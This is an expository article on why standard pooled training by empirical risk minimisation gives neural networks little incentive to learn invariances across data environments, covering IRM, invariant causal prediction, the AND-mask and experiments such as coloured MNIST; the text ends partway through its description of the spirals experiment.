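# Why standard deep-learning training gives networks little incentive to learn invariances

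## Pooled training, environments and invariances

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", using a large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers collect examples, each an input paired with the correct answer (its label), and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. They don't write the rule for recognising a cow themselves. Deep learning is this process applied to a network with many layers, each transforming the output of the layer before it.

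Training examples usually come from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or websites. Some relations between input and label hold in every source, while others hold only in some. A network that relies on relations of the second kind can fail on data from a new source. Standard training pools all the examples and reduces the average error across them. "Learning explanations that are hard to vary" (Parascandolo et al., 2020) argues that this gives networks little incentive to learn the relations that hold in every source.

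### Training by gradient descent

Training starts from a measure of how wrong the network is on a single example, the loss. For classification the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Where the output is a number, half the squared distance between prediction and truth is common. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, gives both, and defines the empirical risk as the average loss over the training set:

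R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, f(x_i; θ) is the network's output for the i-th input, y_i is the label, ℓ is the loss and n is the number of examples. The gradient ∇R(θ) lists, for every parameter, how steeply the average loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving in the opposite direction lowers the loss fastest, so gradient descent repeats one small step many times:

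θ_new = θ − η ∇R(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A count of mistakes has no useful slope, since it stays flat and then jumps, so practitioners replace it with a smooth loss that grows as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes the rest of the training method. Backpropagation computes all the slopes using the chain rule. A deep network's loss surface is too irregular to find its lowest point with certainty, so practitioners settle for parameters that are good enough. Most also estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples, called a minibatch, rather than from the whole set.

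Engineers want a network to have a low expected loss on new examples, but they can't compute that loss because they don't know the probability distribution behind those examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead chooses the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* states this principle for inputs that are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution and labelled by a fixed rule. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If the set of candidate functions is not too rich, every candidate's training average approaches its expected loss as examples accumulate, so the function with the lowest training average has close to the lowest expected loss among the candidates.

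The condition on the candidates matters because, as Bottou and colleagues point out, a function that memorises every training example and guesses elsewhere also has zero empirical risk. Engineers guard against this by randomly setting aside some examples as a test set. This detects memorisation, but not a rule that works throughout the pool and nowhere outside it, because the test examples come from the same pool.

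### Environments and the pooled loss

The standard example of such a rule is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which most cows in a set of labelled photographs stand on green pasture and most camels stand on sand. A network trained on these photographs could do well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it would then misclassify a cow on a beach.

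Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in the first and 90% in the second. Each country is an environment, meaning one source or setting of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for text, with formal book reviews and informal tweets as two environments that have the same task but different vocabulary. The environments share a mechanism, the rule that connects input and label in all of them. For the photographs, the mechanism is roughly the connection between an animal's shape and its species.

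Training on several environments at once means minimising a pooled loss. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, write it as

L(θ) = (1/|E|) Σ L_e(θ)

where E is the set of environments, |E| is their number, and L_e is the average loss on the examples from environment e.

The pooled loss is an average, so it doesn't show how a rule's loss varies between countries, which matters when the rule is applied in a new country. Suppose there are as many camels as cows, camels stand on sand in the same proportions as cows stand on grass, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. The background rule has a loss of 0.20 in the first country and 0.10 in the second, so its pooled loss is 0.15. A rule that goes by shape and errs on 15% of the photographs in both countries, because some animals are far away or half hidden, has the same pooled loss. If a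 third country keeps all its cows on sand and all its camels in meadows, the background rule is wrong every time, while the shape rule still errs on 15%.

Grunenwald and colleagues average the loss over environments, but many training programs average it over examples. The two averages agree when every environment supplies the same number of examples. Otherwise, environments with more examples count for more. With 9,000 photographs from the first country and 1,000 from the second, for example, the background rule's average loss is 0.19. In both versions, the gradient is a weighted average of the environments' gradients, and the parameter update depends on the environments only through that average.

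### What shuffling discards

Data from two countries are not draws from one distribution. Engineers make them look as if they were by mixing everything together at random before dividing it into training and test sets. ERM then treats the mixture as the one distribution and, as Grunenwald and colleagues put it, presumes that the test data follow the same mixture. What goes missing is the record of which example came from where. Shuffling, Arjovsky and colleagues write, is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and the lost record is the very information that would separate a stable relation from an unstable one. (Their own remedy, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, keeps the record and looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment.)

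MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits long used to test classifiers, is a real example of pooling. Its images come from digits that NIST, the US standards institute, collected from Census Bureau employees and Maryland high school students. NIST intended the students' digits as a test on a new population. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) reports that an early evaluation of 46 classifiers found the students' digits significantly harder than the employees'. The handwriting may not be the only reason, since NIST also used different methods to extract the digits from the two groups' forms. MNIST's creators removed this difficulty by mixing the groups. The training set contains 30,000 images from each group, the test set also draws on both, and the published files do not include information about who wrote each digit.

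In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits back to their writers through a laborious image-by-image reconstruction. They found that the order of the file still held some information about the sources. Among the first 58,100 training images, every even-numbered one is by a high school student. They also found that about half the images in a typical run of consecutive examples probably share a single writer, and they recommend shuffling before assembling minibatches. This advice is sound because a batch dominated by one person's handwriting gives a poor estimate of the average gradient. Shuffling therefore has a good technical reason behind it, even though it discards the information about environments.

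Language models usually learn from pooled data too. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that training treats documents from very different websites as equivalent samples and leaves out their web addresses.

### Shortcuts and out-of-distribution tests

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on i.i.d. test data but fail on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test data, which differ systematically from the training data. The feature that such a rule relies on, such as green landscape, is also called a shortcut, or a "spurious feature". The definition includes o.o.d. tests because i.i.d. data alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. The paper acknowledges that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging.

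In one demonstration, researchers trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

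The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on three photographs. The service identified a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its tags for two cows at the seaside included "beach" and "water" and, at best, "mammal". This evidence is anecdotal, but the paper also reports a larger test, using a classifier trained on images from ten camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by passing animals). The classifier misclassified 19% of images taken at those locations on other days and 41% of images from nine new locations in the same region, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the second was still more than double the first. The scenery around the animal is therefore unlikely to be the whole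 explanation; lighting and camera type also vary between sites.

Larger models have this problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) evaluated 15 large models that handle both images and text on a test built from 124 spurious patterns found in realistic questions about images. The models often relied on the misleading cue.

### Two meanings of invariance

An invariance is something that stays the same while something else changes. The word has two meanings in machine learning, and confusing them can lead to wrong conclusions about what networks learn.

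*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) defines invariance across environments as a property of the relation between inputs and label. The relation between a subset X_S of the input variables and the label Y is invariant if the conditional distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment, however much the inputs themselves vary. The paper shows that this holds when X_S consists of exactly the direct causes of Y, provided that whatever distinguishes the environments does not directly affect Y. It may fail if X_S omits a direct cause or includes a variable that Y influences. Invariance is not enough to make a rule useful. If cows and camels are equally common in every environment, a classifier that ignores the picture and guesses at random is invariant.

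Invariance under a transformation, also called a symmetry, is a property of the function the network computes. Let G be a set of transformations, such as all rotations of an image. A function f is invariant under G if f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every g in G. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes this in terms of orbits. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, and an invariant function has the same value on every image in an orbit. The output of an equivariant function changes predictably with the input. For example, if the function outputs a map of the outlines in a picture, rotating the picture rotates the map.

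The two meanings of invariance can coincide. If every camera in a collection is mounted at a different angle, the environments differ by a rotation, and a classifier that is invariant under rotation gives the same answer whichever camera took the picture. The two meanings can also differ, since no simple set of transformations turns a pasture into a beach. The stars and moons example falls in between. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. The cases that follow cover both meanings, with rotated digits as the main test of the second.

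### "Little incentive"

Parascandolo and colleagues set out to explain why current practices in deep learning "provide little incentive for networks to learn invariances", meaning mechanisms shared across environments. This claim leaves open that networks learn some invariances, and the paper concludes only that averaging gradients "might" lead to solutions that ignore them, especially where they are harder to learn than the spurious patterns. But "incentive" is a loose word for a mathematical procedure, and it can cover three different situations. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) distinguishes between partly and fully predictive features, which helps to separate these situations.

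Suppose that shape identifies the animal in most photographs but not all. The background then carries extra information about the rest, and a classifier that uses both can reach a lower pooled loss than one that uses only shape. The objective can therefore penalise invariance to the background, though it may not do so in every case.

Suppose instead that every training photograph is clear and every cow stands on grass. A network can then reach zero loss using either shape alone or background alone. The loss may therefore favor neither rule, in which case something else must determine which one the network learns.

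The remaining possibility lies in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. If shape identifies the object in every photograph and background does so in only nine in ten, the invariant rule has the lowest loss. But gradient descent passes through a sequence of parameter settings, and engineers stop it once the loss is low enough, so training may end at a different rule before it reaches the invariant one.

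## Predicting from a cause and an effect: what pooling does to the best predictor

A shortcut sometimes carries information about the label that the mechanism lacks. Two input variables are enough to work out what this does to the pooled loss. Arjovsky and colleagues use a regression in which one input is a cause of the label Y and the other is an effect of it:

X1 = noise with variance s

Y = X1 + noise with variance s

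X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and s differs between environments. For example, let X1 be the rainfall in a valley, Y the level of its river and X2 the reading of a gauge in the water, each measured as a deviation from its usual value. Valleys with more changeable weather have a larger s. The mechanism is the effect of rain on the river. Given the rainfall, the average river level is X1 in every valley, but the spread around that average varies with s. Only the conditional average is invariant, which is slightly weaker than invariance of the whole conditional distribution.

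### The best weights in one environment

A linear predictor has the form aX1 + bX2, where a and b are weights. Write N for the noise in Y and M for the noise in X2. Substituting the equations above gives

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N − bM

and, because X1, N and M are independent, the mean squared error is

error = (1 − a − b)² s + (1 − b)² s + b²

Choosing a = 1 − b removes the first term. The rest, (1 − b)² s + b², is lowest at b = s/(s + 1). The best weights are therefore 1/(s + 1) on X1 and s/(s + 1) on X2, and the error is s/(s + 1).

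These weights depend on how far each input tends to be from Y. The difference between the rainfall and the river level has variance s, and the difference between the gauge and the river level has variance 1, so the predictor should put more weight on whichever input is usually closer. In a valley with s = 1, the two weights are equal. With s = 9, the weights are 1/10 on the rainfall and 9/10 on the gauge.

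### The pooled predictor

If we pool equal amounts of data from a valley with s = 1 and a valley with s = 9, the average error for any fixed weights equals their error in a single valley with s = 5, because the error is linear in s. The best pooled weights are 1/6 on X1 and 5/6 on X2, with an error of 5/6, or about 0.83. The invariant predictor, which uses X1 alone, has a pooled error of 5.

| Predictor | Training, s = 1 | Training, s = 9 | Pooled | New valley, s = 100 | New valley, s = 1, faulty gauge |
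|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/6)X1 + (5/6)X2 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 69.5 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 9 | 5 | 100 | 1 |

The pooled objective therefore heavily penalises invariance. Neither more data from these two valleys nor a better optimiser would change that, because the invariant predictor does worse in each valley.

Even without pooling, the best predictor for either valley uses the gauge, X2, because the rainfall leaves part of the river level unexplained. If the noise in Y has variance n, the best weight on X2 is n/(n + 1), whatever the variance of X1. When n = 0, this weight is zero and the invariant predictor has the lowest possible loss. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that when some available predictor has zero error in every environment, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for invariance.

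Giving the environments unequal importance doesn't make the predictor invariant. Any weighting of the two valleys amounts to an average s between 1 and 9, so the weight on X2 stays between 1/2 and 9/10. Minimising the error in the worst environment, a common form of robust training, moves the predictor further from invariance. The error is highest in the valley with s = 9, so the resulting predictor has that valley's weights, with 9/10 on the gauge. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, this kind of robust training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors.

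### When the invariant predictor wins

Suppose the next valley has s = 1 and a faulty gauge, whose noise has variance 100 instead of 1. The pooled predictor's error is then (1/6)² × 1 + (5/6)² × 100, or about 69.5, while the invariant predictor's error is still 1.

Suppose instead that the gauge works as before and only the weather differs. With s = 100, the pooled predictor has an error of 3.5 and X1 alone has an error of 100. If the gauge's noise has variance v, the pooled predictor's error is (s + 25v)/36, which exceeds s only when v is more than 1.4 times s. With v fixed at 1, the invariant predictor has the smaller error only in valleys where s is below 5/7, and the difference is at most 0.69. In valleys where s is above 5/7, it has the larger error, and the difference grows without limit as s increases.

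So the case for the invariant predictor depends on which changes one expects. Arjovsky and colleagues allow changes as drastic as replacing X2 with the constant 1,000,000, which would give the pooled predictor an error of roughly 700 billion. They judge a predictor by its worst error over all such changes, with the noise in Y confined to a finite range. X1 alone is the only linear predictor whose worst error is finite. Someone who expects the gauges to keep working has good reason to choose a different standard.

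Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, raise this objection with an example about cows and camels. If the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant predictor ignores the background because its relation to the animal varies. Yet the background would still help in any new environment where it matches more than half the time. Their estimator adds a penalty to the pooled squared error, and the penalty is larger for inputs whose inclusion makes the best predictions differ between environments. The estimator gives the pooled solution when the penalty is set to zero and moves continuously towards the causal solution as the penalty grows, reaching it under additional conditions.

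### Searching for invariant subsets

Finding the invariant relation requires using the environment labels. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues developed from their definition of invariance, tests each subset of the inputs to see whether a single regression fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. It reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the reported set contains only direct causes.

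A variant of the river example shows why the method takes the overlap. Suppose the noise in Y always has variance 1 and only the variance of the rainfall differs between valleys. X1 alone then passes, and X1 and X2 together also pass, because their best weights are 1/2 each in every valley. X2 alone and the empty set both fail. The overlap of the passing subsets is X1, the true cause.

Peters and colleagues also applied the idea to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in cells with interventions than in undisturbed cells, which ruled out the empty set. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant.

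In the original regression, however, every subset fails. Even X1 leaves errors with variance s, which differs between the valleys, so the method finds no cause. The search also quickly becomes slow, since each additional input doubles the number of subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP. For photographs, the inputs are pixels, which are not plausible causes, so there is no useful subset to find.

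### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations. It splits the predictor into a function Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (The name "classifier" is customary even in regression.) The objective has two levels:

minimise Σ L_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

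L_e is again the loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means w acts on the output of Φ. The outer level minimizes error, and the inner level imposes invariance.

In the river example, if Φ keeps only X1, the best classifier multiplies it by 1 in both valleys, so the constraint holds. If Φ keeps only X2, the best multiplier is 2/3 in the valley with s = 1 and 18/19 in the one with s = 9. If Φ keeps both inputs, the best weights also differ between valleys. A fixed blend aX1 + bX2 would also satisfy the constraint if rescaling it couldn't lower the error in either valley. Setting the derivative with respect to the scale to zero gives an equation of the form s × (an expression in a and b) + b² = 0. This can hold for two different values of s only if b = 0, which leaves two options, X1 alone or always predicting zero. The total error across the valleys is 10 for X1 and 20 for predicting zero, so IRM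 selects X1. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the noise in Y to differ between valleys, because that noise doesn't affect the best multiplier.

For a neural network the two-level problem is impractical, since each candidate Φ would need a separate minimisation in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier at w = 1, let Φ produce the prediction itself, and add a penalty. They call this version IRMv1:

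minimise Σ [ L_e(Φ) + λ (dL_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures how much scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would change the loss in environment e. It is zero when no small rescaling helps. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary pooled training.

For the two valleys, the pooled predictor's derivative is +10/9 in the valley with s = 1, where its predictions are too large, and −10/9 in the valley with s = 9, where they are too small. These derivatives cancel in the pooled gradient, so pooled training stops at this predictor. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so they don't cancel. The penalty is about 2.5λ for the pooled predictor and zero for a predictor that uses only X1.

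### Coloured digits

To test IRMv1 on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label of a random 25% of the images. A model that recognised every digit would therefore predict the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, it matched in only 10%.

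Like the noise in the river level, the flipped labels leave some variation that the shortcut can help predict. In training, a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average, ten percentage points more than the best rule based on shape.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
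| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The network trained with ERM relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy was slightly above 85%, the most that colour and shape together allow, so it probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test, where it was fairly close to that of a network that never had access to colour.

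The comparison is biased in IRMv1's favor, though. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings using results that included the test environment, but set ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment a hundred times with random settings and a squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the best IRMv1 run using only the training environments, as one would have to in practice, its test loss was worse than that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty can lead to a nearly invariant network, but they could not reliably tell from the training data which run had produced one.

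### How many environments IRM needs

Grunenwald and colleagues stress that IRM can only remove a shortcut whose relation to the label differs between training environments. If both valleys had s = 5, the weights 1/6 and 5/6 would be best in each and would count as invariant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, therefore treats the design of the environments as the main scientific question, specifically whether they vary the right things for the data to identify the invariant predictor.

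Some variation between training environments is not enough to rule out every shortcut if there are many. Suppose photographs have two background features, greenness and brightness. In one country, a cow raises greenness by 2 and brightness by 1 on average, and in another, by 1 and 2. Camels lower them by the same amounts, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum rises by 3 for cows in both countries. A classifier based on the sum passes IRM's test but fails in a third country where cows lower both features.

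*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows exactly how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has some invariant features and d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments, and the input is a linear mixture of them all. If there are more than d_e environments, IRM's solution uses only the invariant features, barring degenerate cases. If there are d_e or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, because some combination of them looks stable and lowers the loss. There can also be a solution that uses no invariant features and still has a lower training error than the ideal invariant predictor. The river regression and the coloured digits each have one shortcut and two environments, so they have enough environments by this count, but photographs have many more background features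 than anyone is likely to have environments.

Experiments on small linear problems partly fit this count. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) extended the river regression to five causes and five effects in three environments, and scrambled the effects at test time so that they carried no information. In the least noisy environment, test error was 1.62 for ERM, 0.20 for IRMv1, and 0.05 for a reference model trained with the effects already scrambled. The AND-mask, which updates a parameter only when most environments agree on the direction, did about as well as IRMv1. Aubin and colleagues chose the settings without looking at the test data, so these results are cleaner evidence for IRMv1 than those on the coloured digits.

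On two classification problems with three environments, however, neither IRMv1 nor the AND-mask came near the reference model. In the first problem, the shortcut separates the classes more widely than the invariant features do. Both methods approached the best achievable error there once there was about one more environment than shortcut features. In the second, a linear imitation of cows and camels, plain ERM did better than both methods even with more environments. Aubin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the very large weights that the invariant rule requires, which gradient descent is slow to reach.

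When the input is a non-linear function of the features, extra environments no longer remove possibilities one by one. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs resembling the training environments and copies the pooled predictor everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost all training examples resemble the training environments in this sense, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In an environment even moderately far from the training ones, almost no examples do, so the predictor behaves like ERM and is nearly always wrong if the shortcut's relation to the label is reversed. This proves that the objective can have a bad near-optimal solution, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap.

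### The gap between IRMv1 and IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure with very simple inputs and infinite data. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, each of which sometimes disagrees with the label. With the error rates of the original experiment, IRM and the large-λ limit of IRMv1 both give the predictor that uses only shape. But when shape is wrong in 10% of cases in both environments, and colour is wrong in 20% in one and 25% in the other, IRM still gives that predictor, while the limit of IRMv1 depends on colour more strongly than ERM does.

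IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, so it accepts a solution that full IRM rules out. That solution predicts about 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate the positive label, and 0.29 when only shape does. The correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38 in one environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the other. The first prediction is therefore too high and the second too low in both environments, and multiplying both by the same number cannot correct them. Full IRM rejects the solution because a classifier could improve on it by adjusting each prediction separately, and the best adjustments differ between environments.

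When colour is wrong in 90% of cases, the losses are 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the limit of IRMv1. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so they differ only in their confidence. Adding environments doesn't help as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. With actual networks on coloured digits, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well.

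Finite data also cause problems for the exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which IRM works and shifted the error rates by up to half a percentage point, about what random sampling might do. After that, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the rescaling test exactly. A moderate λ can tolerate such deviations, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

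Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's creators, writes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM "was limited", citing these theoretical results and the image benchmark DomainBed. The paper's explanation is that a label provides only a few bits of information about which mechanism produced it, and that the two-level problem is so hard that it requires approximations such as IRMv1. Lopez-Paz still defends invariance as the right goal.

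### How the penalty shapes what a network learns

IRMv1 is one of many penalties that compare environments, and these penalties don't all weaken a shortcut in the same way. Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse them in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. In their analysis, the strength of the penalty corresponds to the temperature, and the network's reliance on a feature corresponds to the magnetisation.

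Their basic model has a single feature, and its weight is the product of two parameters, as if the signal passed through two layers. Training also includes weight decay, a small penalty on large parameters. The size of the learned weight is

|β| = max(0, |c| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

where c is the strength of the feature's relation to the label in the pooled data, m is the curvature of the loss, μ is the strength of the weight decay, and γ measures how much the feature varies across environments in the respect that the penalty targets. The strengths λ₂ and λ₄ belong to two kinds of penalty, one quadratic in the parameters and the other quartic (of the fourth power).

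With both strengths at zero, which is pooled training, γ disappears from the formula.

The quadratic penalty brings γ back into the numerator of the weight, and the quartic penalty brings it back into the denominator. With c = 1, m = 1, μ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.9 without a penalty. The quadratic penalty reduces the numerator to zero at λ₂ = 9.9, so the network drops the feature. The quartic penalty increases the denominator, so the weight falls to 0.09 at λ₄ = 9 and 0.009 at λ₄ = 99 but never reaches zero. If a more stable feature has γ = 0.1 and is otherwise identical, the quadratic penalty removes it only at λ₂ = 99. Any λ₂ between 9.9 and 99 therefore removes the shortcut (γ = 1) and keeps the stable feature.

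Wang and colleagues classify IRM as mainly quartic, with higher-order terms that can make the shortcut's weight rise and fall as λ grows, or drop suddenly. The river regression has two inputs instead of one, but it also shows why a predictor can keep using a shortcut under IRMv1. If the predictor starts with X1 alone, adding a small weight b on the gauge lowers the summed error by about 20b. If the weight on X1 adjusts to match, the penalty grows only in proportion to λb⁴. For small enough b, the reduction in error is always larger than the penalty, so the gauge keeps some weight at any finite λ. That weight is about 0.22 at λ = 100 and about 0.05 at λ = 10,000.

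In experiments with small networks, the penalties mostly behaved as predicted. Matching the average features across environments removed the shortcut at a finite penalty strength, while penalising differences between the environments' losses only shrank it. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties began to damage the stable feature earlier, because random variation between small samples looks like a difference between environments.

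Removing a feature completely helps only if it is the right feature to remove. In the river regression, rainfall is the cause and its distribution differs between valleys, so a penalty that matched the whole distribution of features across valleys would suppress it. Wang and colleagues got the best results in these experiments from penalties built with the features' true sensitivities, which they knew because they had generated the data. They note that a finite number of training environments does not determine those sensitivities uniquely without further assumptions about structure or causes.

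## Two spirals with easy shortcuts: what averaging gradients does

In the river regression, using the gauge lowers the pooled loss. Parascandolo and colleagues mainly address a different case, where the mechanism and the shortcuts can each bring the loss to zero. Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows that give away the moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader can solve every puzzle by following the arrows and notes or by learning to play chess, but only learning to play helps with a third book.

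### How averaging could hide a mechanism

The paper gives three reasons why ordinary training may miss an invariance. One is that training stops once the loss is low enough. If the shortcuts are quicker to learn, the loss may be close to zero before the network has learned the mechanism, leaving almost no gradient to change its parameters. Which the network learns first can depend on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network, which has some invariances built in, or a network already trained on a large dataset may learn the mechanism sooner.

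Another reason is that backpropagation computes each example's gradient without reference to any other example, so the gradient is the same as if that example were the whole dataset. In a dataset of one chess puzzle, the red arrow predicts the solution perfectly. The puzzle's gradient doesn't reflect the fact that other puzzles have no arrows, so any information about what the puzzles share has to come from how training combines their gradients.

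The remaining reason is that training normally combines these gradients with an arithmetic mean, which gives the direction in which the pooled loss falls fastest. If the gradient is (1, 0) for one book and (0, 1) for the other, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), so both parameters change, although each change helps with only one book. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR, since a pattern affects the update if it helps in any environment. They propose something closer to a logical AND, where a parameter changes only if the change helps in every environment, and they accept that this makes training slower.

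### Patchwork solutions and inconsistency

The paper's main illustration is a model with two parameters and two training examples, A and B. The pooled loss is zero at both (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.8), so it doesn't favor either solution. When we train on A or B alone, gradient descent can reach (−0.5, −0.5), but it never ends at (0.8, 0.8) from the same starting positions, as it can when we train on both examples together. Parascandolo and colleagues call solutions like (0.8, 0.8) "patchwork" because they combine different strategies.

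For example, a small network with two hidden neurons has to fit a curve with two rises, one in environment A and one in environment B. In one good solution, the first neuron produces the rise in A and the second produces the rise in B. Changing the second neuron's output weight from 1 to −0.5 then leaves the fit in A almost unchanged but ruins it in B.

The paper turns this into an inconsistency score for a solution θ*:

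I(θ*) = max |L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ)|

The maximum is over all pairs of environments e and e′, and over all θ in a connected region around θ* where the loss in e stays within a small amount ε of its value at θ*. The score is high if some change to the parameters barely affects the loss in one environment but greatly affects it in another. Invariant learning consistency (ILC) is the negative of the average score over random starting points, so it describes a training algorithm rather than a single solution. The paper's title comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote that good explanations are hard to vary.

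Low inconsistency doesn't guarantee that a network has found the mechanism. If both chess books had red arrows, following the arrows could be just as consistent as playing chess. Like IRM, the score can only detect shortcuts that differ between the environments.

To connect the score with averaging, suppose two environments have these losses near a shared minimum at zero:

L_A = ½(0.05 θ₁² + θ₂²)

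L_B = ½(θ₁² + 0.05 θ₂²)

If we change θ₁ until the loss in A reaches ε, the loss in B is 20ε, so the inconsistency is 19ε. The pooled loss doesn't show this difference. Its curvature is 0.525 in both directions, the same as if each environment had a curvature of 0.525 in both directions. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, does distinguish the two cases, because it is about 0.22 when the curvatures are 0.05 and 1, and 0.525 when they are equal. Gradient descent based on the geometric mean would move less than half as fast as on the pooled loss in directions where these environments disagree, and it would not move at all in directions where one of them has no curvature.

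In this example, both ways of averaging lead to the same minimum and differ only in speed. The argument that approaching inconsistent minima more slowly leads a real network to a different, more consistent minimum depends on experiments.

### The AND-mask

A geometric mean of gradients is awkward to use in a neural network. It is undefined when the signs differ, and a single zero stops all movement. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale each component of the gradient, which removes most of the difference between the two means. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the arithmetic mean and multiply each component by a mask:

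m_j = 1 if |Σ sign(∂L_e/∂θ_j)| ≥ τd, otherwise 0

The sum is over the d environments, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At τ = 0, this is ordinary training. At τ = 1, a parameter changes only if the gradients in all environments have the same sign. With ten environments and τ = 0.6, at least eight must agree. With few environments, most changes to τ have no effect. Vera, González and Rey Vega (2023) point out in *Invariant Representations in Deep Learning for Optoacoustic Imaging* that with five environments the signs can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so only the values 1, 0.6 and 0.2 matter.

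The paper proves that as the number of environments d grows, the expected squared size of random gradients falls in proportion to 1/d under averaging, but exponentially under the mask if τ is above zero. With random signs, for example, ten environments all agree on a component with probability 1/512. The paper also proves that the masked gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero during training. This guarantee is weak because the masked gradient is also zero when the environments disagree about every parameter, even if the loss is still high.

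### The spirals experiment

To test the mask, Parascandolo and colleagues created a dataset in which they knew the mechanism. Each input consists of 34 numbers. Two are the coordinates of a point on one of two intertwined spirals, and the label is the spiral it belongs to. The other 32 numbers are the shortcut. Each environment has its own random vector of 32 numbers, which appears unchanged in examples of one class and with its sign reversed in the other. There are 32 training environments with 1,280 examples each. In the test data, the shortcut numbers are random for every example, so a network that relies on them alone can only guess.

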